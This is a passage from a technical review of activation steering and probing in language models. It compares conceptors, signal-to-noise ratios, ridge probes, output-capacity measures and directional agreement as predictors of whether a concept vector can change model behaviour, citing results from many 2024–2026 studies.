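Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, describes a likely case of such a systematic difference. The study computed vectors for 201 mathematical concepts, such as groups and metric spaces, from texts a language model had written about each. Vectors that compare each concept's texts with a single baseline collection share a large component, as one would expect if mathematical prose differs from the baseline in ways unrelated to any particular concept. Gangloff removed this component by subtracting the average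 over all the concepts instead of the baseline's average. This eliminates whatever the concepts have in common, but a confound specific to one concept needs other remedies.

### Conceptors and the quota

A single vector can represent only one direction, but a concept such as political leaning might involve several. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) represent a concept by a subspace, using conceptors, a tool from earlier work on recurrent neural networks. A conceptor is a matrix that preserves the directions in which a set of activations is strong and shrinks the others.

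To build one for sentiment, they took 100 pairs of positive and negative sentences and pooled all 200 activations from one layer. From these they computed the matrix R, which records the average product of every two entries of an activation. The conceptor is:

C = R (R + α⁻² I)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, and α is a setting called the aperture, unrelated to steering strength. The formula is easiest to read one direction at a time. Along each principal direction of R, the activations have some average squared value σ, and the conceptor multiplies that direction by:

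γ = σ / (σ + α⁻²)

With α = 10, the term α⁻² is 0.01. The conceptor then multiplies a direction with an average squared value of 1 by 0.99, one with a value of 0.01 by 0.5, and one with a value of 0.0001 by about 0.01. The quota is the average of these multipliers over all d dimensions, which equals the sum of the conceptor's diagonal entries divided by d. It estimates the fraction of dimensions that the activations occupy.

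Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested whether the quota could be used to choose a layer. They computed it at every layer for three concepts (sentiment, political leaning and depression) in three models with two to nine billion parameters. They also trained a probe at every layer on separate labelled datasets, scored how well it detected the concept using AxBench's method, and correlated that score with the quota across layers. On five of the six datasets, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.96 for every model. On the sixth, which labels people's posts by whether they also post in mental-health forums, it was 0.77 for one model but only 0.15 and 0.07 for the others. The probes on that dataset scored between 0.60 and 0.64 at all layers, so there was little variation for the quota to predict.

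The highest correlation, 0.96, comes from Qwen-2.5-3B on a set of Reddit posts about depression. The quota closely tracked the small differences between layers, but probes scored between about 0.96 and 0.99 at every layer, so the concept could be read well from any of them. The sentiment results are better evidence for the method, with correlations from 0.83 to 0.94 across three datasets and three models.

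These results show that the quota can point to layers where a probe detects a concept well, without any labelled data, but not that the concept accounts for much of the variance there. The calculation pools positive and negative sentences without using their labels, so shuffling the labels would not change the quota. Variation in topic or sentence length counts towards it just as much as variation in sentiment. The quota also rises if all activations are scaled up, because the threshold α⁻² stays fixed.

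The values also vary little. Two hundred sentences can span at most 200 directions, so the multipliers can add up to at most 200. Averaged over layers, the sums ranged from 188.7 to 198.3. In all three models, the sum was lowest for sentiment and highest for depression, which the paper takes as a sign that depression is the more complex concept. On Gemma-2-2B, the sums were 196.4 for sentiment and 197.8 for depression. These differences are weak evidence about the concepts themselves, because the sentences for each concept also differ in other ways.

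They also measured how much of the difference-of-means vector lay within the ten strongest directions of the pooled sentiment activations. On the two Gemma models, these directions contained at least 95 percent of its squared length, compared with about 10 percent when the directions were computed from only the positive or only the negative sentences. So the shift between positive and negative lies almost entirely in the strongest directions of the pooled activations, which is very different from the 0.02 percent example. The figures were lower on Qwen. However, the sentences were written in pairs that differ in sentiment, which inflates the concept's share of the variance.

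Conceptors can also steer, by multiplying the activation instead of adding to it as ordinary steering does. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues measured the share of 500 new prompts per concept on which the steered answer scored higher on the target than the unsteered one, so 0.5 means no effect. On Gemma-2-9B, conceptors reached 0.72 for sentiment, 0.60 for political leaning and 0.57 for depression, while the better of two additive methods reached 0.61, 0.51 and 0.55. On the 2B model, conceptors reached 0.53 for political leaning and 0.54 for depression. The additive method they call difference of means differed from the usual one because it subtracted the average of random sentences from the average of positive and negative sentences together, so that it would favour neither side. The comparison therefore doesn't show that conceptors outperform a standard vector from negative to positive.

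### Does a larger share predict better steering?

The most direct test compares the variance share with steering success over many concepts. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, did this with 38 multiple-choice datasets, of which 26 concern personality and opinions, 5 truthfulness and 7 safety. They used six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their measure is a signal-to-noise ratio:

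SNR = Δ² / (W₊ + W₋)

W₊ and W₋ are the variances within the groups with and without the concept. For groups of equal size, the variance share is SNR/(SNR + 2), so it ranks concepts in the same order as SNR.

Bhattarai and Alhanai computed the steering vector and the SNR from half of each dataset. On the other half, they added the vector at several strengths and recorded how much the model preferred the desired answer to the undesired one. They defined steerability as the slope of the line relating this preference to strength. They treated each combination of dataset and layer as one observation and found that the correlation between SNR and steerability was 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model.

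Such a correlation could arise just because some layers have both a high SNR and a strong response. Comparing concepts at the same depth, by removing the average differences between layers, still gave a correlation of 0.74 over all models. Comparing layers for the same concept, by removing the differences between datasets, also gave 0.74, although the rank correlation fell to 0.56. SNR did slightly better than most of the alternatives, which included how closely individual pairs point along the steering vector.

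Part of this relationship probably comes from how the two quantities are defined. The slope is the effect per unit of strength, and one unit of strength adds the whole vector. If a model responds in proportion to what is added, doubling the vector's length doubles the slope. It also quadruples the SNR's numerator, which is the vector's squared length. An appendix partly addresses this by comparing SNR with squared length alone. On the personality datasets, SNR predicted steerability better for five of the six models, so length is not the whole explanation. Scaling every vector to the same fraction of the activation's length would have been a cleaner test.

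Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that SNR predicts steering because it reflects how accurately the vector recovers the concept's true direction. They tested this on artificial activations for which they had chosen the true direction. Each activation was the sum of the concept and a random selection of other features, in 512 to 5,120 dimensions. Across 6,000 runs, the rank correlation between SNR and the cosine between the vector and the true direction was 0.91. SNR had almost no relationship with how much the features overlapped, and a weak negative correlation with how many were active at once (−0.33).

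The worked example predicts roughly this outcome. Under its rule, the stray part is 1/√(n × SNR) times as long as the intended shift. Every artificial run used 400 pairs, so n was fixed and accuracy had to rise with SNR. The experiment shows that the rule still holds when the noise is less regular, but it involved no language model and no steering, so the link from an accurate direction to a successful intervention is still an inference.

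If the inference is right, more examples should help most with concepts that carry a small share of the variance, and should weaken the correlation between that share and steerability. Repeating the 38-dataset study with different numbers of examples would test this.

An earlier study seems to contradict the correlation. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, pirate speech and impersonations of Marie Curie. They found no correlation between how well separated the positive and negative examples were and how strongly, on average, the steered answers showed the behaviour (r = −0.045).

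The two results conflict less than they seem to. Bas and Novak did not divide the separation by the spread within each group, so a concept with a large separation could still carry a small share of the variance. Their paper also describes the measure inconsistently, in one place as a distance between activations and in another as a difference in how strongly the example texts express the behaviour. They scored how much of the behaviour the steered answers contained, whereas Bhattarai and Alhanai measured how fast the model's preference changed with steering strength. Under Bas and Novak's scoring, a model that is already agreeable would get a high score for agreeableness even if the vector did nothing.

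The experiments with more data fit the worked example well. As examples were added, the raw difference between the averages shrank, but steering improved and worked best at higher strengths, as expected if much of the vector from a small sample is noise. In the example with Δ = 2, the estimated vector has a length of 9.3 with 100 texts per group and 2.2 with 10,000. The shorter vector is more accurate, but it needs a larger multiplier to produce a push of the same size.

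Neither study shows that a large share of the variance makes steering work. Bhattarai and Alhanai say they don't know whether the models use the separation they measured. A model can separate a concept clearly at a layer where steering has no effect. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained probes that classified a concept with more than 93 percent accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, but adding the difference of means at early layers did not change the probability of the target word.

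## Why a direction that reveals a concept may not change it

Researchers can use a concept vector to detect a concept, by scoring activations along the vector, or to steer the model toward it. A vector that detects a concept well may still steer poorly, because steering also depends on how the later layers respond to the changed activations.

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen trace one cause of the gap to the way researchers train probes.

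### Where a probe's weights come from

Their probes predict a number, such as a year of birth, as a weighted sum of the activation's entries. Training minimises:

Σ (prediction − true value)² + λ Σ (weight)²

The first sum runs over the n texts. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary least squares is the case λ = 0 and gives a plain probe. Raising λ above 0 gives a ridge probe, fitted by ridge regression, which is a form of regularisation.

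The penalty's effect is easiest to see with the axes rotated to match the principal components of the activations. Coordinates along different components are uncorrelated, so training reduces to a separate problem for each one. Let z be an activation's coordinate along one component and f the true value, both measured from their averages. The weight w on that component minimises Σ(wz − f)² + λw². Setting the derivative to zero gives w(Σz² + λ) = Σzf, and dividing by n gives:

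w = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

The variance is the average of z². The covariance is the average of z × f, which measures how much the coordinate and the target rise and fall together.

Without the penalty, the formula divides by the variance alone. Even a component unrelated to the target has some covariance with it by chance, typically σ_z σ_f/√n, where σ_z and σ_f are the standard deviations of the coordinate and the target. Dividing by the variance σ_z² gives a weight of about σ_f/(σ_z √n), so the plain probe can put a very large weight on an irrelevant component if the activations vary little along it.

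Take 8,000 texts and a target with a standard deviation of 1. One component has a real link to the target, and another has only a chance covariance:

| Component | Variance | Covariance | Weight with λ = 0 | Weight with λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked to the target | 4 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.095 |
| Unrelated to the target | 0.0001 | 0.00011 | 1.1 | 0.00009 |

The plain probe weights the unrelated component nine times as heavily as the linked one. This hardly affects its predictions, because the activations vary little along the unrelated component, which typically adds only about 0.01 to the result. But if a researcher uses the weights as a steering vector, almost all of the push is along that component. With the penalty (λ/n = 1.25), the unrelated component's weight is about a thousand times smaller than the linked one's.

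This argument explains why a plain probe can fail at steering, but it doesn't prove that a ridge probe will succeed. Emneby and colleagues stress that they are not claiming that the directions a model uses have high variance. If a model used a low-variance direction, the ridge penalty would shrink the probe's weight on that direction too.

### Birth years and a toy model

Testing intervention faithfulness requires knowing the correct output, so Emneby and colleagues chose two cases where it is known. Their intervention loss is the average squared difference between the output after an intervention and the correct output.

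In the first case, Llama-2-7B completed "[name] was born in 19" for 8,000 people, and the researchers averaged the possible decade digits, weighted by the model's probabilities. At the last token of one person's name, they then replaced the activation's component along the chosen direction with another person's. If the model uses that direction for birth years, giving someone born in the 1920s the component from someone born in the 1980s should move the predicted digit from 2 towards 8.

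For comparison, they used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction by gradient descent to make these replacements work, regardless of how well it predicts the year.

| Llama-2-7B, birth years | Plain probe | Ridge probe | Trained on interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Intervention loss | 13.7 | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| Variance along the direction | 0.02 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
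| Angle to the intervention-trained direction | 84.7° | 26.3° | 0° |

Doing nothing also gives an intervention loss of 13.7, so the best predictor of the birth year was useless for changing it. The direction that changed it best was a poor predictor, given that always guessing the average year would give a prediction error of 1. Control was still only partial, since the typical miss (the square root of the loss) fell from 3.7 decades with no intervention to 2.7 with the ridge probe and 2.5 with the trained direction.

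The plain probe spreads its weight over thousands of components, so some combination of them might still have had an effect. Emneby and colleagues searched for one among combinations of the 100 most heavily weighted components and found none.

The second case is a four-layer transformer trained on sequences of symbols from a process with three hidden states. The best possible predictor of the next symbol tracks the probability of each state, which the researchers could calculate exactly. These probabilities sum to one, so only two can vary freely, and each method finds a plane instead of a single direction. The plain probe recovered the probabilities almost perfectly, but its plane lay 89.8° from the one trained on interventions. Its intervention loss was 0.214, compared with 0.0020 for the ridge probe and 0.0019 for the plane trained on interventions.

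Testing the probes on new data would have revealed the plain probe's flaw on Llama, where its error rose from 0.05 on the training names to 0.38 on new ones, while the ridge probe's error barely changed. The same test would not have helped on the toy model, where the plain probe predicted new sequences about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe, but steering with it still had no effect on the output.

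Chance covariance can't explain the main toy result either, because that probe was fitted to every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. Some low-variance components still covary slightly with the target in the full set, and the researchers leave open why. One component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 92 percent of the probe's squared weight.

A direction can have high variance without being useful. On Llama, the first principal component had a variance of 25,570, about 6,700 times the variance along the ridge probe's direction, yet the probe gave it little weight. When the ridge penalty λ is large, the probe's weights become proportional to the covariance with the target, so a component that varies for unrelated reasons still gets little weight.

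This work has some limits. Emneby and colleagues chose λ by its intervention loss and reported that loss on the same data. They tested only one full-sized language model, and their theory covers probes that predict a number, whereas most probes sort texts into categories.

### From the probe to the difference of means

If the target is 1 for texts with the concept and 0 for texts without it, the covariance between the activations and the target is proportional to the difference of means. The ridge probe's direction therefore approaches that of the difference-of-means vector as λ grows. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) studies a similar family of directions that runs from Fisher's discriminant to the difference of means.

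*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) orders the three basic methods for finding a concept vector by how much weight they give to the variance of the score. A probe maximises only how well the score predicts the label. The difference of means maximises that predictive power multiplied by the score's variance. As variance gets still more weight, the direction approaches the first principal component, which doesn't depend on the label. This fits the AxBench results, in which difference of means steered better than probes or principal components.

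The angles between these vectors can be large. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examined 150 probes covering 25 tasks in two models. Multiplying a probe's weights by the covariance matrix of the activations gives its activation pattern, which describes how activations differ when the probe's score differs. The pattern pointed in almost the same direction as the difference of means, with a median cosine of 0.99. The median cosine between the weights and the pattern was only 0.30 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.23 on Qwen-2.5-7B. The weights also changed more than the pattern did when the probe was trained on a different selection of questions.

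In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), the vectors are even further apart. Directions that detect which values a text emphasises had cosines of only 0.01 to 0.09 with the mean-shift directions that changed that emphasis in Llama-3.1-8B's writing. The paper compares these cosines to chance. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so the comparison is fair for the smallest cosines, but 0.09, though small, is too large to be accidental.

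A low cosine between two vectors can exaggerate how differently they work as probes, because it counts every dimension equally, including thousands along which activations hardly vary. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared probes for truthfulness trained on different kinds of text. Plain cosines between probes explained 56 percent of the differences in how well a probe worked on another kind of text, while cosines weighted by the variance of the activations explained 98 percent. Two probes can therefore be nearly perpendicular and still give similar scores. The plain cosine still matters for steering, because the researcher adds the whole vector, including the parts that don't help detect the concept.

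### Invented places and code fences

A difference-of-means vector can also fail to change the concept it reveals. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-2-2B questions about real and invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The model often made up an answer. A difference-of-means vector perfectly separated questions about invented things from questions about real ones, but adding it made the model refuse less often and make up more answers. The vector was nearly orthogonal to a direction that promotes words of refusal, such as "cannot" (cosine −0.06). Galeone and colleagues suspect that it captures differences in how the prompts are built.

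A mixed direction, made by rotating a direction for cautious opening words 15° towards the refusal direction, produced more refusals. On subtler inventions, such as a fictitious treaty, refusals rose from 13 to 60 percent, and the model wrongly refused only one of 55 real questions. It's unclear how much the rotation contributed, because every angle from 0° to 90° produced refusal rates of 80 to 90 percent in a trial with 20 invented items, and the harder test included only the 15° version.

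Formatting was much easier to control. When asked for data in JSON format, the model always wrapped its answer in code-block marks. Galeone and colleagues subtracted the output weights for those marks from the output weights for an opening brace, which starts a plain JSON answer. The resulting direction both detected the wrapping and removed it every time, with a push only 0.6 percent as long as the activation. A second direction, computed from activations with and without the wrapping, was nearly perpendicular to the first.

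The angle between a reading direction and a separately built writing direction was close to 90° for both behaviours, although only one was easy to steer. Galeone and colleagues conclude that this angle doesn't predict steerability. The two writing directions differed in how well they could also read. The format direction separated the two formats almost perfectly, while the refusal direction scored only about 0.7 at telling invented items from real ones. This suggests that how well a writing direction reads may predict steerability, but two behaviours are too few to establish a rule.

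*Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports a similar failure across several architectures and model sizes. Steering along the directions of hallucination probes corrected none of the errors. For factual mistakes, this may be partly because a direction that marks an answer as wrong doesn't contain the right answer.

### How strongly later layers respond

The angle between two vectors leaves out the layers that come after the push. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, calculate the effect of those layers directly. They represent a concept by a set of words and ask how a small push v changes the total probability of those words as the next token. To a first approximation:

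change in probability = capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Before a model produces probabilities, it gives every token a score called a logit. Capacity measures how much the push changes the logits relative to one another. It is the standard deviation of the changes, with each token weighted by its probability. A push that raises every logit by 1 has zero capacity and leaves the probabilities unchanged. If only two tokens are possible, equally likely, and the push changes their logits by +1 and −1, its capacity is 1.

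Responsiveness depends on how likely the concept's words already are. It equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is their total probability, so it is 0.5 when q is one half and about 0.03 when q is one in a thousand. Alignment is the correlation between each word's logit change and whether the word belongs to the concept's set. It is negative if the push mostly promotes other words.

Capacity doesn't depend on the concept's words, so it can be calculated for any direction in the activation space:

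capacity² = vᵀGv, where G = JᵀFJ

The matrix J records how each logit changes with each entry of the activation, and F converts changes in logits into changes in probabilities. J has a row for every token in the vocabulary, so it is too large to build in full. Shafran and Geva instead compute the product Gv. They calculate Jv with one forward derivative pass through the remaining layers, multiply it by F, and backpropagate the result to the layer of the push. They repeat this for many vectors to find the directions with the greatest capacity.

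In four models with seven to nine billion parameters, capacity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about one percent of the available dimensions, and the exact directions varied with context. Difference-of-means vectors for 50 concepts had 90 percent more capacity than random directions, and probes had 38 percent more.

This suggested a way to improve probes. For each concept, Shafran and Geva averaged G over the training texts and kept the 128 directions with the greatest capacity. They then trained an ordinary probe but projected its weights back onto those directions after every step, so the probe could not put weight on directions the later layers ignore. They scored steered text for both the concept and fluency:

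| Model | Median gain in steering score over an ordinary probe |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 118% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57% |
| Mistral-7B | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% |

Restricting the probes lowered median detection accuracy only from 93.8 to 90.4 percent, so most of the ordinary probes' loss in steering came from weights that contributed little to detection. However, the restricted probes often did no better than difference of means. Like the ridge penalty, the restriction mainly corrects a weakness that difference of means has to a smaller degree. Its advantage over the penalty is that it can keep a low-variance direction that strongly affects the output, because it doesn't use variance as a proxy for influence.

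High capacity at a token isn't enough if the vector is poorly aligned there. In one example, the researchers used the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and added a difference-of-means vector for "green" at different tokens. The last token had more than three times the capacity of earlier ones, but the vector's alignment was only 0.14 there, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". Adding the vector at "green" had 3.2 times as much effect on the final answer as adding it at the last token.

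In a larger test on 16,000 web texts, Shafran and Geva compared cases in the top and bottom quarters of each factor. Relative to cases where all three were high, low capacity reduced the effect by 84 percent and low responsiveness by 95 percent. Low alignment could reverse it, making the concept's words less probable. These figures depend on a rough definition of a concept's words. It includes any token that occurred in the examples of the concept but never in the neutral ones, so some tokens will be included by accident.

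### Predicting steering from the output vocabulary

Computing capacity requires derivatives through all the remaining layers. Billa proposes a test that needs less compute because it skips those layers. At the end of a transformer, the model rescales the last activation and multiplies it by an output matrix to get the logits. The logit lens applies this final step to an activation from an earlier layer. Billa's measure, A_lin, is the share of prompts for which the logit lens ranks the correct next word first. The prompt "Paris is the capital of" counts toward this share if "France" has a higher logit than every other token in the vocabulary.

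Billa wrote 25 sets of prompts, each with two possible one-word answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "metal" and "wood", and analyzed 24 of them. The sets had similar sizes and wording, which mattered because A_lin had no clear relationship with steerability among five earlier sets that differed in format and number of answers. For each new set, Billa added a difference-of-means vector at every layer and recorded the largest rise in the probability of the target word.

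The rank correlation between this rise and the highest A_lin at any layer was between 0.86 and 0.91 on five models. On Gemma-2-2B, for instance, continents had an A_lin of 0.41 and a rise of 0.20, while "dangerous" and "safe" had an A_lin of zero and a rise of 0.001.

Many sets had values close to zero on both measures, which raises the correlation. Among sets with A_lin above 0.1, the correlation was still between 0.84 and 0.93 on three of the models, but only about 0.5 on Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B.

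A_lin was also much better than a trained probe for choosing which layer to steer. For sequences such as the days of the week, steering at the layer with the highest A_lin raised the target's probability by 0.35, compared with 0.004 at the layer with the most accurate probe.

Odd and even numbers were an exception, with an A_lin of 0.27 on Gemma-2-2B but a rise of only 0.006. The activations often pointed to the right answer, but the concept vector, which is the difference between the two groups, did not point to the word that steering was meant to promote. When Billa passed that vector through the output matrix, more than 13,000 tokens ranked above "odd".

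The predictor and the test both concern the probability of a single next word and depend on the same output matrix. A high A_lin means that the activation already favours the correct word, so it is unsurprising that a push at that layer can change which word is most probable. A_lin also reflects whether the model can answer the prompt correctly. In the five earlier sets, it ranged from 0.47 to 0.95 on prompts Gemma-2-2B answered correctly and from 0 to 0.17 on the others.

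Billa's results therefore support using A_lin to choose concepts and layers for changing the next word. They are much weaker evidence about tone or other properties of a whole answer. At layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, A_lin was zero for all five of the earlier sets, but difference-of-means vectors added at that layer had some success on AxBench, which grades whole answers. AxBench used different concepts, so its results don't directly contradict Billa's, but they are a reason not to abandon a concept just because its A_lin is zero.

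### Mathematics and emotions

Gangloff also measures the link between a concept vector and a word, but accounts for the intermediate layers. A concept's writing vector is the direction that, when added at a given layer, most raises the logit of the concept's name. Gangloff computed writing vectors from the derivatives of the final activation, averaged over news articles. Gangloff then compared them with the ordinary concept vectors, called reading vectors, for 48 emotions and 136 mathematical concepts in two DeepSeek models built on Qwen, with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

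For the second half of the table, Gangloff added the reading vector and ranked all tokens by how much their probability rose. A rank of 1 means that the probability of the concept's name rose the most.

| | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine with the writing vector, emotions | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Median cosine with the writing vector, mathematics | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Median rank of the name, emotions | 46–60 | 20–40 |
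| Median rank, mathematics with everyday names ("ring") | 160–200 | 1,900–3,700 |
| Median rank, other mathematics | 1,500–3,800 | 16,000–29,000 |

Reading vectors for mathematical concepts are hardly closer to their writing vectors than random directions would be. Those for emotions are closer, but a cosine of 0.09 still corresponds to an angle of about 85°. Pushing the activation along a reading vector moves it along the writing vector by the length of the push times the cosine. By this estimate, a reading vector needs to be 50 to 100 times as long as the writing vector to promote the name of a mathematical concept equally, and 11 to 18 times as long for an emotion. Text becomes incoherent long before a push reaches the length needed for mathematical concepts.

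Name length could explain some of the gap. Most emotions have one-token names but most mathematical concepts don't, and the writing vector covers only the first token of a longer name. Gangloff therefore repeated the comparison using only one-token names, checking how often a reading vector was closest to its own writing vector among 12 candidates. On the 32B model, this happened for 78 percent of emotions and 28 percent of mathematical concepts, compared with 8 percent expected by chance. The gap remained, although the test included only 15 mathematical concepts.

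Among mathematical concepts, Gangloff found that a larger cosine went with a better rank for the concept's name, with correlations of −0.75 and −0.85 on the two models (a lower rank number is better). Galeone and colleagues compared a reading direction with a separate direction for refusal and found that the cosine between them did not predict whether a whole behaviour was controllable. That is a broader test than Gangloff's, whose cosine predicts only how much a vector promotes one word.

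Gangloff tested how steering affected complete texts by having each model write while steered, then passing the finished text through the same model without steering and scoring the model's activations along the reading vector. This score, the readout, can reflect only changes in the text, because the steering vector is no longer being added. On prompts unrelated to the concepts, such as "How many seconds are in a week?", adding a vector 30 percent as long as a typical activation moved the readout in the intended direction for 48 of 53 concepts on the 32B model and 36 on the 7B model. The names of the concepts almost never appeared in the 7B model's texts.

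A second language model acted as judge, comparing steered and unsteered texts without knowing which was which. To check the judge's sensitivity, Gangloff first inserted one sentence about a concept, without naming it, into an unsteered text. The sentence raised the readout by 0.15 standard deviations, and the judge preferred the edited text as more about the concept by a net 33 percentage points. Strong steering raised the readout more, by 0.21 standard deviations, but the judge's net preference was only between 0 and 1 point. A rising readout is therefore weak evidence that steering has worked, because steering changed the texts in a way that raised the readout without adding any more of the concept that a reader could recognise.

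Steering had more effect where the concept was already relevant. In the 7B model's texts about one mathematical structure, adding the vector for a more general structure raised the frequency of that structure's name from 0.51 to 0.73 per 100 words. This fits Shafran and Geva's finding on responsiveness, since the name was already a plausible next word.

Gangloff did not steer whole texts with emotion vectors in the same way, so the direct comparison between emotions and mathematical concepts relies on the cosines and the ranks of the names. The difference may arise because an emotion affects the tone of almost any next word, whereas a mathematical sentence often continues with a connective such as "therefore", whatever its subject. If so, mathematical vectors should steer better where the next word could name an object or a concept, but Gangloff did not test this.

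## Whether the concept looks the same across examples

A difference-of-means vector averages over examples that may have little in common. The average matches each text's shift if the concept changes all their activations in the same way, but if the shifts differ, it may not match any of them, and adding it can push some inputs away from the concept.

### Directional agreement and separability

Two measures describe this consistency, and both start from pairs of texts that differ in the concept, such as one question with two different answers. Let dᵢ be the activation with the concept minus the activation without it for pair i, and let v be the average of these differences. Directional agreement is the average cosine between the individual differences and v:

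agreement = (1/n) Σ cos(dᵢ, v)

It equals 1 if all the differences point the same way, and is close to 0 if they point in unrelated directions.

Separability ignores the pairing. It is d′, the gap between the two groups' mean scores along v divided by their typical spread:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2)

Here m₊ and m₋ are the mean scores with and without the concept, and s₊² and s₋² are the variances of the scores. Two small cases with the same vector show how far the measures can differ:

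| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| First pair, without → with | (0, 0) → (2, 0) | (0, 0) → (2, 6) |
| Second pair, without → with | (8, 0) → (10, 0) | (1, 0) → (3, −6) |
| Vector v | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Directional agreement | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Separability d′ | 0.5 | 4 |

In case A, the concept always adds (2, 0), but the texts vary so much for other reasons that one text without the concept scores 8 and one with it scores 2. In case B, the scores cleanly separate texts with the concept from texts without it, but each difference has a large component perpendicular to v, and these components cancel in the average. Adding v to (0, 0) gives (2, 0), which is 6 units from the activation the concept produces.

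Neither measure is enough to predict whether steering will work. In case A, steering should work if later layers respond to a rise of 2 from any starting point, but not if they respond only to scores above some fixed threshold. In case B, it should work if the second dimension doesn't affect later layers.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Early papers on steering mostly reported average effects. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect on each input separately. They used 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about a model's personality, opinions and goals. One dataset tests whether a model prefers a small reward now to a larger one later. They computed each vector from activations at the answer letter, A or B, and shuffled which letter marked the target answer so that the vector would not simply represent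 a letter.

They then added the vector at multiples from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded the target letter's logit minus the other letter's. The slope of this difference against the multiple is the steerability score that Bhattarai and Alhanai later adopted. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

For every behaviour, the slopes varied widely and were negative for some inputs, nearly half of them in several datasets. Some datasets had two separate groups of inputs, sometimes with one group moving towards the target and the other away from it, so the average slope described neither group.

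The answer letter explained much of this variation in many datasets. In one dataset, steering worked better when B marked the target answer, and in another it worked better when A did. Shuffling the letters can't remove this bias, because it lies in how the model responds to the vector. After shuffling, half of the individual differences include a shift from A to B and the other half include a shift from B to A, much as in case B. Directional agreement in this format therefore depends partly on how large the concept's shift is compared with the letter's.

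Tan and colleagues tested two quite different models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, and found that mostly the same datasets were easy to steer on both. They concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. But a dataset combines a concept with specific questions and an answer format, so this doesn't show that the concept alone determines steerability.

They also added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked on the original prompts usually still worked, though less well on average, especially on Qwen. The vectors carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the added instruction. This is a practical problem, because people often want to steer a model towards behaviour it doesn't normally show.

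### What agreement predicts

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause in the activations. For each of 36 datasets from the same collection, they computed a vector from 250 pairs on Llama-2-7B-Chat and tested it on 500 other questions. Steering moved about a third of all inputs the wrong way, ranging from 3 to 50 percent across datasets. Datasets with higher directional agreement or higher d′ had larger average effects and fewer reversed inputs.

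Braun's longer treatment, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, also compares the length of the individual differences with the length of their average. The individual differences were about twice as long as the average in the most steerable datasets, and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If every difference has the same length L, these ratios convert directly into agreement:

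agreement = (1/n) Σ (dᵢ · v)/(L‖v‖) = ‖v‖²/(L‖v‖) = ‖v‖/L

Agreement was therefore roughly 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 in the least steerable. If the differences within 500 pairs pointed in random directions, agreement would be about 1/√500, or 0.04. So a dataset with an agreement of 0.2 has a common direction, but most of each difference lies outside it.

Cancellation also shortens the vector. Braun and colleagues added each vector at its own length, so datasets with low agreement tended to receive weaker pushes, which alone would reduce the average effect. The share of reversed inputs is better evidence, because halving a small push roughly halves its effect but doesn't change the sign.

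The thesis repeats the separability test along two other directions, one from a logistic probe and one from Fisher's discriminant. Even in the poorly steerable example dataset, the two groups separated completely along Fisher's direction and overlapped only slightly along the probe's. This separation means little, because the thesis measured it on the same 1,000 activations used to find the directions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, some direction will almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly, even if their labels are random.

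Another experiment casts doubt on whether agreement causes good steering. Braun and colleagues built vectors from seven kinds of prompt. Some added an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, some added five worked examples, and some left out the answer letter. For the same dataset, the cosine similarity between the resulting vectors ranged from only 0.07 to 0.86. Yet no kind of prompt was clearly best, and the vectors from each kind moved 29 to 43 percent of inputs the wrong way.

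Prompts with instructions or examples produced much higher agreement. With some of them, a vector from just ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from the full data on most datasets. These vectors did not steer better, so higher agreement was not enough to improve steering. The likely reason is that texts with the behaviour all began with similar wording, and texts without it all began with the opposite wording. This adds the same shift to every difference, which raises agreement without making the concept itself more consistent. All the tests used the original prompt format, which may also have put vectors from other formats at a disadvantage.

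Agreement is therefore more useful for comparing concepts under one recipe than for choosing between recipes. The thesis concludes that better training data can't fix unreliable steering, because the cause is how the model represents the behaviour. Its experiments support this only for difference-of-means vectors. On AxBench, vectors trained specifically for steering did far better at the same layer.

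### Six models and 38 datasets

Bhattarai and Alhanai show that the link between directional agreement and steerability isn't unique to Llama-2. They measured agreement with the same formula as Braun and colleagues and compared it with their own signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). Across combinations of dataset and layer, the correlation between agreement and steerability was 0.63 to 0.82, depending on the model.

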